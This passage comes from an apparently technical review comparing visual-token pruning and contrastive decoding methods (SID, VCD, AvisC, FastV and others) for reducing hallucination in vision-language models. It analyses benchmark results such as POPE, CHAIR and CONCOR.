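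MINT combines keep-high pruning with contrastive decoding. It keeps the visual tokens with the highest layer-2 attention scores, hides the rest from the deeper layers, and subtracts the output scores of a branch that has no image. The objection about lost evidence applies in full, because the pruning is keep-high. Wang and colleagues report a 4 percent improvement in mitigating hallucinations caused by distracted perception, and that the model perceives 5 percent more visual details. Those figures are for the complete method, so the gains could come from either the pruning or the subtraction.

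*AgilePruner* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how keep-high pruning affects captions. It compares attention-based methods with methods that choose tokens as different from each other as possible, with 64 tokens kept in LLaVA-1.5. The attention-based methods it tests take their scores from the image encoder, so their selection doesn't depend on the question.

| Method | Selection | Sentence-level CHAIR | Instance-level CHAIR | Recall |
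|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | All tokens | 51.0 | 13.9 | 78.7 |
| FasterVLM | Attention | 45.4 | 13.5 | 69.3 |
| PruMerge+ | Mainly attention | 45.2 | 15.6 | 66.7 |
| VisPruner | Mainly attention | 49.8 | 15.0 | 72.6 |
| DivPrune | Diversity | 57.4 | 18.0 | 76.4 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that attention-based pruning makes captions more conservative and suppresses hallucination. Fewer captions contain an invented object, but the instance-level hallucination score barely changes with FasterVLM and gets worse with the other two attention-based methods. The captions also omit many more of the objects in the image. Most of the improvement seems to come from naming fewer objects, so it only weakly supports the idea that pruning sharpens the model's focus.

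The ranking reverses on POPE. With 64 tokens, DivPrune scored 85.5 and FasterVLM 77.4, compared with 85.9 for the unpruned model. So about a ninth of the tokens can hold nearly all the evidence needed for POPE, but the ninth with the highest attention scores inside the encoder holds less of it. Baek and colleagues attribute the difference to image complexity. Attention-based selection did better on the text-recognition part of MME (140 against 130), where the pictures tend to have plain backgrounds. It did worse on counting (120 against 140), where the evidence is spread across the scene.

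Published POPE scores for FastV vary widely. With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5, Wen and colleagues report 58.6, Zhang and colleagues 48.0, and Baek and colleagues 35.5. This variation makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

### Small details, text and location

The evidence for small objects is indirect. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, which uses a padded image of a ruler, the pruning method SparseVLM kept padding and dropped the patches with the digits 2, 3 and 4, and the model answered wrongly. After the correction, SparseVLM kept those patches and the model answered correctly. Text offers a broader test because a few patches can decide the answer.

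Short text in photographs survives keep-high pruning fairly well. With 144 tokens on LLaVA-1.5, FastV scored 53.6 on TextVQA, which asks about such text, compared with 51.7 for random selection and 36.9 for reversed FastV. Zou and colleagues found that random selection beat FastV on more than half of their benchmarks but failed on text. Tokens that show a sign or a label do seem to get high attention. Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL show that whole pages and charts are harder.

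| Test | All tokens | FastV, 25% kept | FastV, 10% kept | D2Pruner, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 76.2 | 74.7 | 66.4 | 70.5 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 77.4 | 63.7 | 38.6 | 52.0 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 91.0 | 71.3 | 36.9 | 57.5 |
| POPE | 87.7 | 81.5 | 65.5 | 78.3 |

On a dense page, nearly every patch holds text that someone could ask about. A better way of scoring tokens helps, but even D2Pruner lowers the DocVQA result by more than a third when it keeps a tenth of the tokens.

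The losses are also severe when the model has to locate an object. In the RefCOCO tests, it reads a phrase such as "the man on the left" and draws a box around the object. An answer counts as correct if this box and the reference box overlap by more than half of the total area they cover. Wen and colleagues removed 77.8 percent of the visual tokens and averaged the results over eight test sets. Accuracy was 57.8 percent without pruning, 23.2 percent with random selection and 18.8 percent with FastV. Nearly all their scores are close to multiples of 1/101, which suggests about a hundred examples per set, so the ranking of the pruning methods is less certain than the large drop in accuracy. Milder pruning does much less damage. Zhang and colleagues found that FastV kept about 80 percent of LLaVA-1.5's localization performance with half the tokens removed, and D2Pruner kept 90 percent.

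Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bifocal*, found the same gap between general and precise tasks across ten pruning methods and three model families. When three of the methods cut LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens to a third, the model retained 94 to 98 percent of its performance on general questions but only 10 to 14 percent on localization. To test whether better selection would solve the problem, they kept 144 of the 576 tokens and varied which ones. One version used the correct bounding box to select patches on the target.

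| Tokens kept | Correct boxes on one RefCOCO test set (%) |
|---|---|
| All 576 | 64.5 |
| 144 chosen using both the image and the question | 51.8 |
| 144 on the target object | 39.1 |
| 80 chosen patches and 64 identical averages of the whole image | 56.6 |
| 80 chosen patches and 64 averages of local regions | 63.0 |

Keeping the target and little else gives the worst result. The version that includes the 64 identical averages does better than the best selection of 144 real patches, even though the averages contain no detail about any region. Their value must lie largely in their positions, which give the model a spatial reference for locating the object. A patch of empty wall can therefore matter to the answer even though it shows no part of the object, and no score based on content would rank it highly.

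Yin and colleagues' method, Bifocal, still uses decoder attention. It first collects patches relevant to the question, patches that represent the rest of the image, and averages of the remaining patches. It then ranks these tokens inside the language model by the attention they receive from the text, adjusting for how densely they are packed. With about a quarter of the tokens, it kept more than 90 percent of performance in every group of tasks, including text recognition and localization, on all three models. This shows that pruning by attention can work when the tokens to be ranked already cover the whole picture, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the attention step.

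## Does pruning push answers toward "no" or toward generic text?

Xiao and Zhou's claim that SID biases a model toward "no" or generic answers could refer to either the pruned branch's output or the model's final answers. The pruned branch, run alone, may answer "no" more often because it lacks the evidence for an object. But SID subtracts that branch's output, so the final answers can shift toward "yes".

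### How a reference that favors "no" produces "yes"

Suppose a photograph shows a clock high on a wall, and the model is asked whether there is a clock. The full branch scores "yes" at 1.2 and "no" at 1.5, so on its own it would wrongly answer "no". The reference branch, without the clock's tokens, scores "yes" at 0.4 and "no" at 1.6. With α = 1, the final scores are 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 2.0 for "yes" and 2 × 1.5 − 1.6 = 1.4 for "no". The answer becomes "yes" because the reference branch scored "no" so far above "yes".

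The general condition follows from the contrastive rule. With *m* for the margin of "yes" over "no", the answer changes only if both branches favor the same answer and

$$|m_{\mathrm{ref}}| > \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}\,|m_{\mathrm{full}}|.$$

At α = 1, the full branch's answer changes only if the reference favors it more than twice as strongly as the full branch does. At α = 2.6, a factor of about 1.4 is enough. Raising α therefore allows more answers to change, but a "yes" or "no" can still flip only where the reference branch gives the same answer.

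### What SID does to the yes-rate

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding to measure the output of each method's reference branch alone and then of the full method. The table gives percentages for two parts of POPE.

| Decoding | COCO random: accuracy | COCO random: yes-rate | GQA adversarial: accuracy | GQA adversarial: yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
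| Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| SID's pruned branch alone | 79.0 | 23.6 | 74.2 | 43.1 |
| SID after subtraction | 87.9 | 42.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 |
| Noised image alone | 76.7 | 28.2 | 71.5 | 41.3 |
| VCD after subtraction | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

Both weakened branches answer "yes" less often than the normal model, and subtracting them makes the model answer "yes" more often. This raises accuracy on the COCO questions, where the normal model answers "yes" too rarely. On the GQA questions, where it already answers "yes" too often, accuracy falls from 80.9 to 79.9 percent with SID.

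The POPE yes-rate of 23.6 percent and accuracy of 79.0 percent can't both be right. Half of POPE's questions ask about absent objects, so a model that answers "yes" to 23.6 percent of the questions can get at most 23.6 + 50 = 73.6 percent right. If the accuracy is correct, the yes-rate could be anywhere from 29 to 71 percent. The GQA figures for the pruned branch don't have this problem, and they show a clear drop in the yes-rate, from 54.0 to 43.1 percent.

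On the GQA questions, SID correctly identifies an additional 2.8 percent of the present objects, but it also wrongly reports an additional 4.8 percent of the absent ones as present. These figures are calculated from the yes-rate and accuracy. On a balanced test, with all values in percent, recall is yes-rate + accuracy − 50, and the false-positive rate is yes-rate − accuracy + 50.

SID also raised the yes-rate in Yin and colleagues' other tests. On the three COCO versions of POPE, with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and with Qwen-VL, the yes-rate rose in all nine cases, by 1.6 to 5.9 points. Accuracy rose by less than a point on the random questions and fell by 0.3 to 1.4 points on the popular and adversarial ones.

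The plausibility constraint did not cause the shift. With sampling on the random GQA questions, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 had a yes-rate of 45.6 percent. The constraint alone lowered it slightly to 45.1 percent, while SID raised it to 49.1 percent.

Yin and colleagues argue that extra "yes" answers raise accuracy when they bring the yes-rate closer to 50 percent and lower it when they push the rate further away. But in their results on the adversarial COCO questions, SID raised the smaller LLaVA-1.5's yes-rate from 42.6 to 47.9 percent, and accuracy still fell from 83.6 to 82.3 percent. More "yes" answers help only if most of the answers that change are about objects in the picture, and on adversarial questions many are about plausible objects that are not there.

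### A prompt that simply asks for "yes"

To test whether such gains require any visual correction, Yin and colleagues added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. This instruction raised the smaller LLaVA-1.5's score on the random COCO questions from 87.1 to 87.6 percent, slightly below the 87.9 percent it reached with SID. The larger model scored 90.2 percent with the instruction and 87.2 percent with SID. The instruction beat SID in eight of the nine COCO cases.

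A second control changes the output instead of the prompt. It replaces the answer with "yes" when the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a set threshold. With this control, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 89.6 percent on the random questions.

SID could match the accuracy of these controls for a different reason, so comparing them at the same false-positive rate is more informative. A method that uses the picture to correct answers should then find more of the present objects than the output rule, which relabels close calls. On the random COCO questions, SID and the output rule both wrongly accept about 4.5 percent of the absent objects, but SID finds only 80 percent of the present ones, while the output rule finds 84 percent.

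### Why the weakened branch favors "no"

Yin and colleagues argue that image noise makes the model overlook parts of the picture. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answers four when asked how many uncut fruits an image contains. With 100, 300 and 500 steps of noise, the answer falls to three, two and zero. On this account, the model answers "no" about a noised photograph because it has failed to detect the object. The noise hasn't induced a hallucination for VCD to subtract, and in the fruit example VCD's final answer is still four.

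This is a single example, and it involves noise rather than pruning. The same reasoning could apply to SID, whose reference branch drops the tokens most likely to show the object. But if Huo and colleagues are right that the later layers fill in the usual objects, the pruned branch should answer "yes" about plausible objects, including absent ones.

### Two opposite results for the pruned branch

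Huo and colleagues' own test of the 100 lowest-scored tokens supports that expectation. The recall and false-positive rates calculated earlier imply that this branch answered "yes" to about 82 percent of the random COCO questions, compared with 23.6 percent for Yin and colleagues. Its accuracy was 55.3 percent, compared with their 79.0 percent.

The two tests may differ in several ways:

- **Layer.** Huo and colleagues cut at layer 3. Yin and colleagues place the cut only "after the early decoder layers". A later cut would leave more evidence in the text positions, which could explain why their branch is so much more accurate. With that evidence, the branch might also reject absent objects instead of guessing "yes".
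- **Number of tokens.** SID normally keeps a tenth of the visual tokens, about 58, while Huo and colleagues kept 100 in this test. Fewer tokens should mean less evidence, so this difference alone would predict a less accurate branch in Yin and colleagues' test. It could still affect which answer the model gives when it has little to go on.
- **Model.** Both groups used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but their unpruned models behave differently. Greedy decoding gives a yes-rate of about 48 percent in Huo and colleagues' results and 39.2 percent in Yin and colleagues'. The wording of the prompt or the version of the software may differ.
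- **Contrast strength.** α has no effect on a branch that runs alone, so it can't explain this conflict. It matters only for the final answers.

The two groups also got different results with image noise, which involves no pruning. In Huo and colleagues' test on the random questions, noise lowered accuracy only from 88.8 to 88.0 percent and the yes-rate by about one point. Yin and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 10 points and the yes-rate by about 11. So something other than the pruning settings must differ between the tests, such as the prompt or the amount of noise.

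Later work reports yes-rates closer to Yin and colleagues' starting point, which averages 40.7 percent across their three COCO versions. Bendre and colleagues' unpruned LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 41 percent of the COCO questions, and the yes-rate in *CONCOR* was 41.2 percent.

These are the yes-rates for LLaVA-1.5's final answers, in percent. The figures for Huo and colleagues are calculated from their accuracy and F1.

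| Test | Before subtraction | After SID |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, COCO random | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Yin and colleagues, COCO adversarial | 42.6 | 47.9 |
| Yin and colleagues, GQA adversarial | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| *CONCOR* | 41.2 | 43.6 |
| Huo and colleagues, COCO random | 48 | 52 |
| Huo and colleagues, COCO adversarial | 58 | 45 |

Only the last row shows a shift toward "no", and there is reason to doubt it. With greedy decoding, recall should be the same on the random and adversarial versions. In Yin and colleagues' figures, SID's recall is 80 percent on both. Huo and colleagues' figures imply 91 percent on the random version and 79 percent on the adversarial one, so at least one of their published pairs of accuracy and F1 is questionable. Much of the case for SID depends on their adversarial result.

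Bendre and colleagues' measurements with the official SID code also point to a shift toward "yes", apparently even when the questions the model answered "no" are included. Applying SID's average shift to every question raised accuracy. Most of the model's errors were missed objects, so the average shift must be toward "yes".

Xiao and Zhou report that recall for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 0.31 to 0.18 with SID. If their SID runs followed the standard rule, the reference branch must have favored "yes" on the lost questions more strongly than the full branch did. Under that rule, the missing cues can't have caused the loss by making the reference answer "no", since subtracting a "no" raises the score of "yes". The reference would have had to guess "yes", as Huo and colleagues' pruned branch does.

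A different model and where the tokens are pruned in it could produce such a reference, and a high α would let it change more answers. But SID raised recall on most of the models in that test, so the loss is not a general effect of keep-low pruning.

### Keep-high pruning does push toward "no"

Keep-high pruning has no subtraction step to reverse the effect. When Huo and colleagues kept only the 100 highest-scored tokens, LLaVA-1.5's yes-rate fell from about 48 to 39 percent on the random COCO questions and from about 58 to 47 percent on the adversarial ones.

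Pruning more tokens seems to have a much larger effect. Baek and colleagues report a POPE score of 35.5 for FastV with 64 tokens, compared with 85.9 for the unpruned model. The score is presumably F1, since an accuracy of 35.5 percent would be well below chance. If the pruned model is no worse than chance, an F1 of 35.5 means it answers "yes" to only about 11 to 28 percent of the questions. Other groups found higher scores for FastV with the same number of tokens, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

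### Captions and open answers

The claim that pruning pushes answers toward generic text has been tested much less. "Generic" could mean vague, with few objects or details, or stereotyped, with the objects usually found in that kind of scene. The experiments described here measure length, detail, objects mentioned and refusals, but none directly tests whether pruning replaces specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal".

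Keep-high pruning makes captions somewhat vaguer. Baek and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged 101.4 words without pruning. When three methods kept 64 tokens, chosen by attention in the image encoder, the averages fell to between 91.4 and 96.7 words. The captions also mentioned fewer of the objects in the picture, as the earlier recall figures show. Both declines were smaller with 128 tokens. For FasterVLM, which selects by attention alone, going from 64 to 128 tokens raised the average caption length from 94.0 to 97.0 words and recall from 69.3 to 75.4 percent.

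Another experiment by Baek and colleagues fixed the number of tokens at 64 and varied how many were chosen by attention rather than by diversity. Captions averaged 101.1 words and mentioned 76.4 percent of the objects when no tokens were chosen by attention, compared with 94.0 words and 70.5 percent when three quarters were. How much a caption covers therefore depends on the selection rule as well as the number of tokens. FasterVLM's captions also concentrated on the main objects, while those from the diversity-based method were broader and more speculative.

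SID's pruned branch, run alone, seems to produce stereotyped text. When LLaVA-1.5 was given only the 100 lowest-scored visual tokens, 63.2 percent of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 49.6 percent normally. The branch's sample captions, such as the one with a couch and a remote control but no dog, list things that fit the scene. Subtracting this branch should make the final caption less stereotyped.

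The few measurements after subtraction mostly suggest that it doesn't make text vaguer. *CONCOR* counted adjectives, adverbs, numerals and spatial expressions in captions of 500 images. All five contrastive methods tested produced more of these words per 100 words than ordinary sampling did. Adding such words can itself increase hallucination. When *CONCOR* gave a model a more descriptive opening with no extra objects, the share of continuations with a hallucinated object rose from 20.0 to 31.7 percent, although their length stayed the same.

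Huo and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to rate the captions' level of detail on a ten-point scale. With sampling, SID raised the average from 5.79 to 6.01 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 5.67 to 5.85 on LLaVA-NeXT. InstructBLIP's score rose slightly and Shikra's fell slightly. In a separate test, SID's captions were a little shorter than those from plain sampling. Together, these results suggest that SID does not push captions toward generic text.

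In the comparisons described earlier, SID named slightly more of the objects in the picture than plain sampling, but far fewer than beam search. Beam search also chooses words differently, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

Yin and colleagues found small losses on open-ended tasks with greedy decoding. SID lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 83.8 to 81.9 on NoCaps, a captioning test, and from 65.7 to 64.9 on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open questions. It also raised the sentence-level CHAIR score from 21.6 to 24.9. Huo and colleagues instead report a lower CHAIR score and a rise on LLaVA-Bench from 63.4 to 68.7. Yin and colleagues' starting CHAIR score is less than half of Huo and colleagues', which suggests that their captions were much shorter. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so neither LLaVA-Bench result is strong evidence. We also can't tell from a lower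 score whether the answers were generic or simply wrong.

Refusals such as "unanswerable" are generic answers, and SID makes them less common. *Lost in Contrast* used 166 photographs that don't contain the information needed to answer the questions asked about them. They come from VizWiz, a collection of images and questions from blind users. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model correctly declined to answer. SID could not run on a few of the images with the two Qwen models.

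| Model | Ordinary decoding | SID | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.5 | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 25.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 16.3 | 15.9 | 15.1 |

The extra answers did not make the models more useful. The score for correct answers barely changed for Qwen2.5-VL (26.3 percent before SID and 26.5 after) and fell for the other three models. *Lost in Contrast* added an instruction that allows the model to abstain, and traced part of the loss under VCD to the reference branch. That branch usually responded more strongly to the instruction because its image was already unclear, so the subtraction removed the refusal. This is the same reversal as with "no", but the mechanism was measured only for perturbed images, not pruned tokens.

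## Which counterfactual gives the better reference?

Each way of building a reference branch creates a different counterfactual. VCD adds noise to the image, so its branch shows how the model answers about a degraded picture. MACD masks an object, so its branch shows how the model answers about the same scene with that object hidden. SID's branch doesn't correspond to any picture, because the later layers lose the high-scored tokens only after other positions have absorbed part of their content.

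Suppose a cup adds 3.0 to the margin of "yes" over "no", and 1.0 of that reaches the text positions in the first three layers. A perfect mask removes all 3.0 from the reference branch, while pruning after layer 3 removes only 2.0. With α = 1, the cup contributes 2 × 3.0 − 0 = 6.0 to the final margin with the mask and 2 × 3.0 − 1.0 = 5.0 with pruning. In principle, the mask gives the cleaner reference, provided that it hides the right thing and covering the cup adds nothing new to the picture.

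### Blanking pixels and dropping tokens

Covering part of a picture often adds something new. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when researchers black out parts of a photograph to find out which parts an image classifier uses. Their main example was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides filters across the whole image and cannot skip the missing parts. When they blacked out small patches of a flatworm photograph, the network classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they covered. Across many photographs, its answers shifted toward mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, and with a quarter of the image covered, they had little to do with the picture.

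A vision transformer processes an image as a set of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens of the unwanted region without filling it. The transformer kept its original answer or chose a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Retraining on images with half the patches removed reduced ResNet-50's bias considerably but made little difference to the transformer. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that filling an area with a fixed color does not necessarily remove information, because a network can base its prediction on the pattern of the filled areas.

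These results favor dropping tokens, as SID does, over covering pixels, as MACD does. But Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens before the first layer, when each one still contained only its own patch. SID drops them much later, so it avoids the artificial shapes of a mask but leaves some of the evidence in the remaining tokens. None of the methods compared here drops an object's patches at the input to the image encoder, which would avoid both problems but require running the encoder a second time.

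Researchers who switch off parts of a language model to study what those parts do face a similar choice. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) lists four replacements for a component's output: zero, its average, noise, or its value on another input. It describes the last option as the most principled because such values occur naturally. Zero is the simplest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that using averages or values from other inputs removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what the inputs share. Similarly, a reference branch should lose the evidence in this picture and keep the model's general knowledge of language and scenes.

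Borrowing visual tokens from another photograph would bring that photograph's objects into the reference. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes "deletion", the loss of the original information, from "spoofing", the distortion that comes from the replacement value. An unusual internal state involves spoofing only if the later computation treats the replacement differently from an absence of information.

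In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024) directly test the choice of replacement in vision-language models. Their method, Attentional Vision Calibration (AvisC), keeps a few high-attention visual tokens in the reference branch and overwrites the rest. They varied only what replaced the other tokens. The table shows the results, in percentages, for LLaVA-1.5 on the random COCO questions of POPE, with the yes-rate calculated from their precision and recall.

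| Replacement for the other tokens | Accuracy | Recall | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference branch | 84.5 | 86.1 | 52 |
| Zeros | 87.9 | 87.5 | 50 |
| Ones | 80.0 | 97.4 | 67 |
| Noise | 88.5 | 83.0 | 45 |

With the same selection of tokens, the model can answer "yes" to 45 or 67 percent of the questions, depending on the filler. AvisC uses a high contrast strength here (α = 2.5), which magnifies any effect of the filler. Even so, a shift toward "yes" or "no" can't by itself show that the selection rule kept or removed the wrong evidence.

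Setting a token to zeros also differs from dropping it, because the zeroed token still takes a share of the attention. In LLaVA-1.5's language model, a zero vector produces a zero key, which has a score of 0 with every query. The attention formula turns that score into *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1 before normalization. If 76 kept tokens each have a score of 3 and 500 zeroed tokens each have a score of 0, the zeroed tokens receive about a quarter of the attention that goes to the image.

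### How much evidence noise leaves in place

Noise may change the image too little, which is the opposite of the problem with a badly filled gap. When Huo and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 only the noised image, its accuracy fell by less than a point on the random POPE questions and from 79.3 to 78.9 percent on the adversarial ones. The reference branch therefore still had nearly all the evidence needed for these questions. Yin and colleagues' noised branch lost more accuracy but remained far above chance.

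Subtracting a reference branch that answers almost as accurately as the full branch can still change answers, because the two may differ in confidence, but there is little reason to expect the changes to correct errors. Huo and colleagues argue that the correct word usually still ranks first in the noised branch, so subtracting that branch does little to raise the word's score.

Noise affects captions more than "yes" or "no" answers, so VCD's reference contains more of the intended errors when the model writes freely. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 49.6 to 56.7 percent on the noised images, compared with 63.2 percent for the low-scored tokens.

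### A direct test of the subtracted signal

*CONCOR* measures what the subtraction does before sampling or a plausibility constraint can influence the answer. It uses 2,000 COCO images, each with a question that asks which of five objects is visible. One object is present and four are absent. To choose the absent ones, it counts how often objects appear together:

$$C(a,o)=\frac{N(a,o)}{N(a)},$$

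where *N*(*a*) is the number of COCO images with object *a*, and *N*(*a*,*o*) is the number with both *a* and *o*. One absent object has the strongest link to any single object in the picture, and another has the strongest average link to all of them. A third has the weakest average link, and the fourth is random. For an image with a backpack, a book, a phone and a knife, the wrong options are a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink. About 90 percent of the COCO images with a backpack also include a person, which makes that option tempting.

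The model answers with a letter from A to E. Each question appears in five different orders, and an answer counts as correct if the model chooses the right object in at least three of them. For each option *w*, the difference between the two branches is Δ(*w*) = *z*<sub>full</sub>(*w*) − *z*<sub>ref</sub>(*w*). The Contrastive Grounding Margin (CGM) compares this difference for the present object *g* with its average over the four absent objects *h*:

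$$\mathrm{CGM}=\Delta(g)-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{h}\Delta(h).$$

Subtraction adds α times the CGM to the present object's average lead, so it helps when the CGM is positive. Suppose the original branch scores the correct option at 5.0 and the wrong options at 4.0 on average, while the counterfactual branch scores them at 3.0 and 3.5. The correct option's score differs by 2.0 between branches and the wrong options' average by 0.5, so the CGM is 1.5. With α = 1, the correct option's average lead grows from 1.0 to 2.5.

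The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with α = 1 in every column except the last. "Corrected" is the number of questions whose answer changed from wrong to right, and "spoiled" is the number whose answer changed from right to wrong.

| Method | Mean CGM | CGM above zero | Accuracy | Corrected | Spoiled | Accuracy at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | 71.1% | – | – | – |
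| VCD | −0.029 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.393 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.279 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.254 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 | 87.2% |

Noise gives the worst reference here. It helps the present object on fewer than half of the questions, and a stronger contrast makes the loss larger. SID helps the present object on three quarters of the questions and corrects about half of the model's 578 errors. It also makes 81 correct answers wrong, about 6 percent of those the model had right.

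On the questions where SID changes a right answer to a wrong one, the subtraction lowers the correct option's score by 0.76 and raises the winning wrong option's score by 1.52. The pruned branch must therefore score the correct option higher than the full branch does. We would expect this if the low-scored tokens sometimes contain the evidence. A higher α strengthens the subtraction where it harms as well as where it helps, and SID's accuracy falls to 77.2 percent at α = 3. This makes it more plausible that a high contrast strength hurt SID in Xiao and Zhou's video tests.

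VCD lowered accuracy and SID raised it on all four models tested, including the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and two sizes of InstructBLIP. On the larger LLaVA-1.5, SID reached 93.0 percent, compared with 87.2 without contrast and 91.0 with AvisC. The order of the mean CGMs on the smaller LLaVA-1.5 also held in smaller tests with images from two other collections, Open Images and Objects365. COCO's annotations miss some objects, so an option labeled absent may be in the picture. *CONCOR* simulated more of these gaps by deleting 10 or 20 percent of the annotations, and the order stayed the same.

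### Correction or less randomness?

ICD's subtraction favors the present object on 93.6 percent of the questions, which is puzzling because its reference branch has the complete image and is changed only by a misleading instruction. *CONCOR* samples its answers, which could explain the result without any correction of the model's beliefs.

Suppose the full branch favors the right option over one rival by a margin of 1.0, and the reference branch favors neither. Plain sampling chooses the right option 73 percent of the time. Subtraction with α = 1 doubles the margin and raises this to 88 percent, and α = 3 raises it to 98 percent. Greedy decoding would choose the right option every time without subtraction. An indifferent reference can therefore produce positive CGMs, higher accuracy and further gains at α = 3. The reference only needs weaker preferences than the full branch, and lowering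 the sampling temperature would raise accuracy in the same way.

AvisC shows signs of this. On the questions it corrected, its reference branch scored the present object's letter 17.4 points lower than the full branch did, the strongest wrong letter 16.2 points lower and the other letters 14.5 points lower. For SID, the corresponding changes were at most about 2 points. Such a large drop for every letter suggests that letters are no longer likely answers in AvisC's reference branch. If that branch also scores the letters about equally, the CGM mostly measures how strongly the full branch already favored the correct one.

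SID's results fit this explanation less well. Reduced randomness alone should help more at α = 3, but SID's accuracy falls. Its reference branch evidently favors some tokens over others, and subtracting some of these differences helps while subtracting others hurts. Running *CONCOR* with greedy decoding, or adding plain sampling at a lower temperature, would show how much of each method's gain comes from correction rather than reduced randomness.

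*CONCOR* tests the same methods on POPE, again with sampling. Recall and the false-positive rate are percentages, and *d*′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, is calculated here from those two rates.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 74.4 | 8.1 | 2.05 |
| VCD | 76.6 | 10.4 | 1.99 |
| SID | 78.3 | 8.9 | 2.13 |
| AvisC | 76.0 | 7.0 | 2.18 |

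SID gives more "yes" answers, both correct and incorrect, but recall rises by 4 points and the false-positive rate by less than 1. *CONCOR* is therefore too harsh in attributing SID's gain to a bias toward "yes". SID's discrimination improves slightly, whereas VCD's falls, although part of SID's improvement may again come from less randomness.

### AvisC and the opposite choice of tokens

AvisC challenges the idea behind SID because its reference keeps the high-attention tokens that SID removes, which Woo and colleagues call "blind tokens". They found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP concentrate attention on a few tokens even when the image is uniform and irrelevant to the question. They think these tokens hold little detail, and that lower-attention tokens hold the details that identify an object.

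The method selects layers in order of their attention to the image, highest first, until they account for half of the total. It then averages the attention each visual token receives across the heads of those layers. The reference branch keeps the tokens whose average is more than one standard deviation above the mean and replaces the others with zeros before the first decoder layer.

Woo and colleagues report that zeroing the high-attention tokens hardly changes the model's answer, while zeroing all the others often leaves "yes" and "no" almost equally likely. But the two groups differ in size. If the attention scores followed a bell curve, about 16 percent of the tokens, or some 90 of 576, would exceed the threshold, so zeroing the others would remove more than five times as many. Huo and colleagues compared groups of equal size and found that keeping the 100 highest-scored tokens preserved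 far more accuracy than keeping the 100 lowest-scored.

Which of the two methods performs better depends on the test. All results in this table are for LLaVA-1.5. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for the caption measures.

| Test | No contrast | SID | AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CONCOR*, five options, sampling: accuracy | 71.1 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Huo and colleagues, adversarial POPE, sampling: accuracy | 78.7 | 82.6 | 77.5 |
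| Huo and colleagues, adversarial POPE, greedy: accuracy | 79.3 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| Huo and colleagues, greedy captions: sentence-level CHAIR | 49.6 | 44.2 | 45.3 |
| *CONCOR*, AMBER captions: responses with hallucinations | 46.4 | 39.0 | 48.0 |

AvisC does well at multiple choice but not on *CONCOR*'s captions. One reason may be that the opening of a caption influences the rest. *CONCOR* had the unmodified model continue captions that each method had begun. Openings written with AvisC raised the hallucination rate of the continuation from 21.3 to 23.3 percent, while those written with SID raised it to 22.5 percent.

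Ranking tokens by attention does not by itself determine how good the reference is. In Huo and colleagues' selection test, a reference that kept the highest-scored tokens made captions worse than using no reference. AvisC also keeps high-attention tokens, yet it lowered the sentence-level CHAIR score in the same set of experiments. It differs from the reference in that test in the layers it uses for scoring, the number of tokens it keeps, its replacement of the other tokens with zeros, and the point at which it intervenes.

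*DAMRO* (Gong, Ming and colleagues, 2024) builds its reference from the 10 tokens of LLaVA-1.5 that receive the most attention from the image encoder's summary vector. These tokens often lie in the background and may carry some information about the whole image but little about their own patch. Subtracting this reference raised average POPE accuracy from 82.1 to 85.3 percent, only slightly above VCD's 85.0. SID's reference is also supposed to carry general rather than local information. Tokens from either end of the attention ranking could provide that, so the success of one choice doesn't refute the other.

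AvisC's choice is risky because some high-attention tokens do show the object in question. *Instruction-Aligned Visual Attention for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, IAVA, designed to exclude these tokens. IAVA builds its reference from tokens that receive much attention under a general request to describe the image but less under the actual question.

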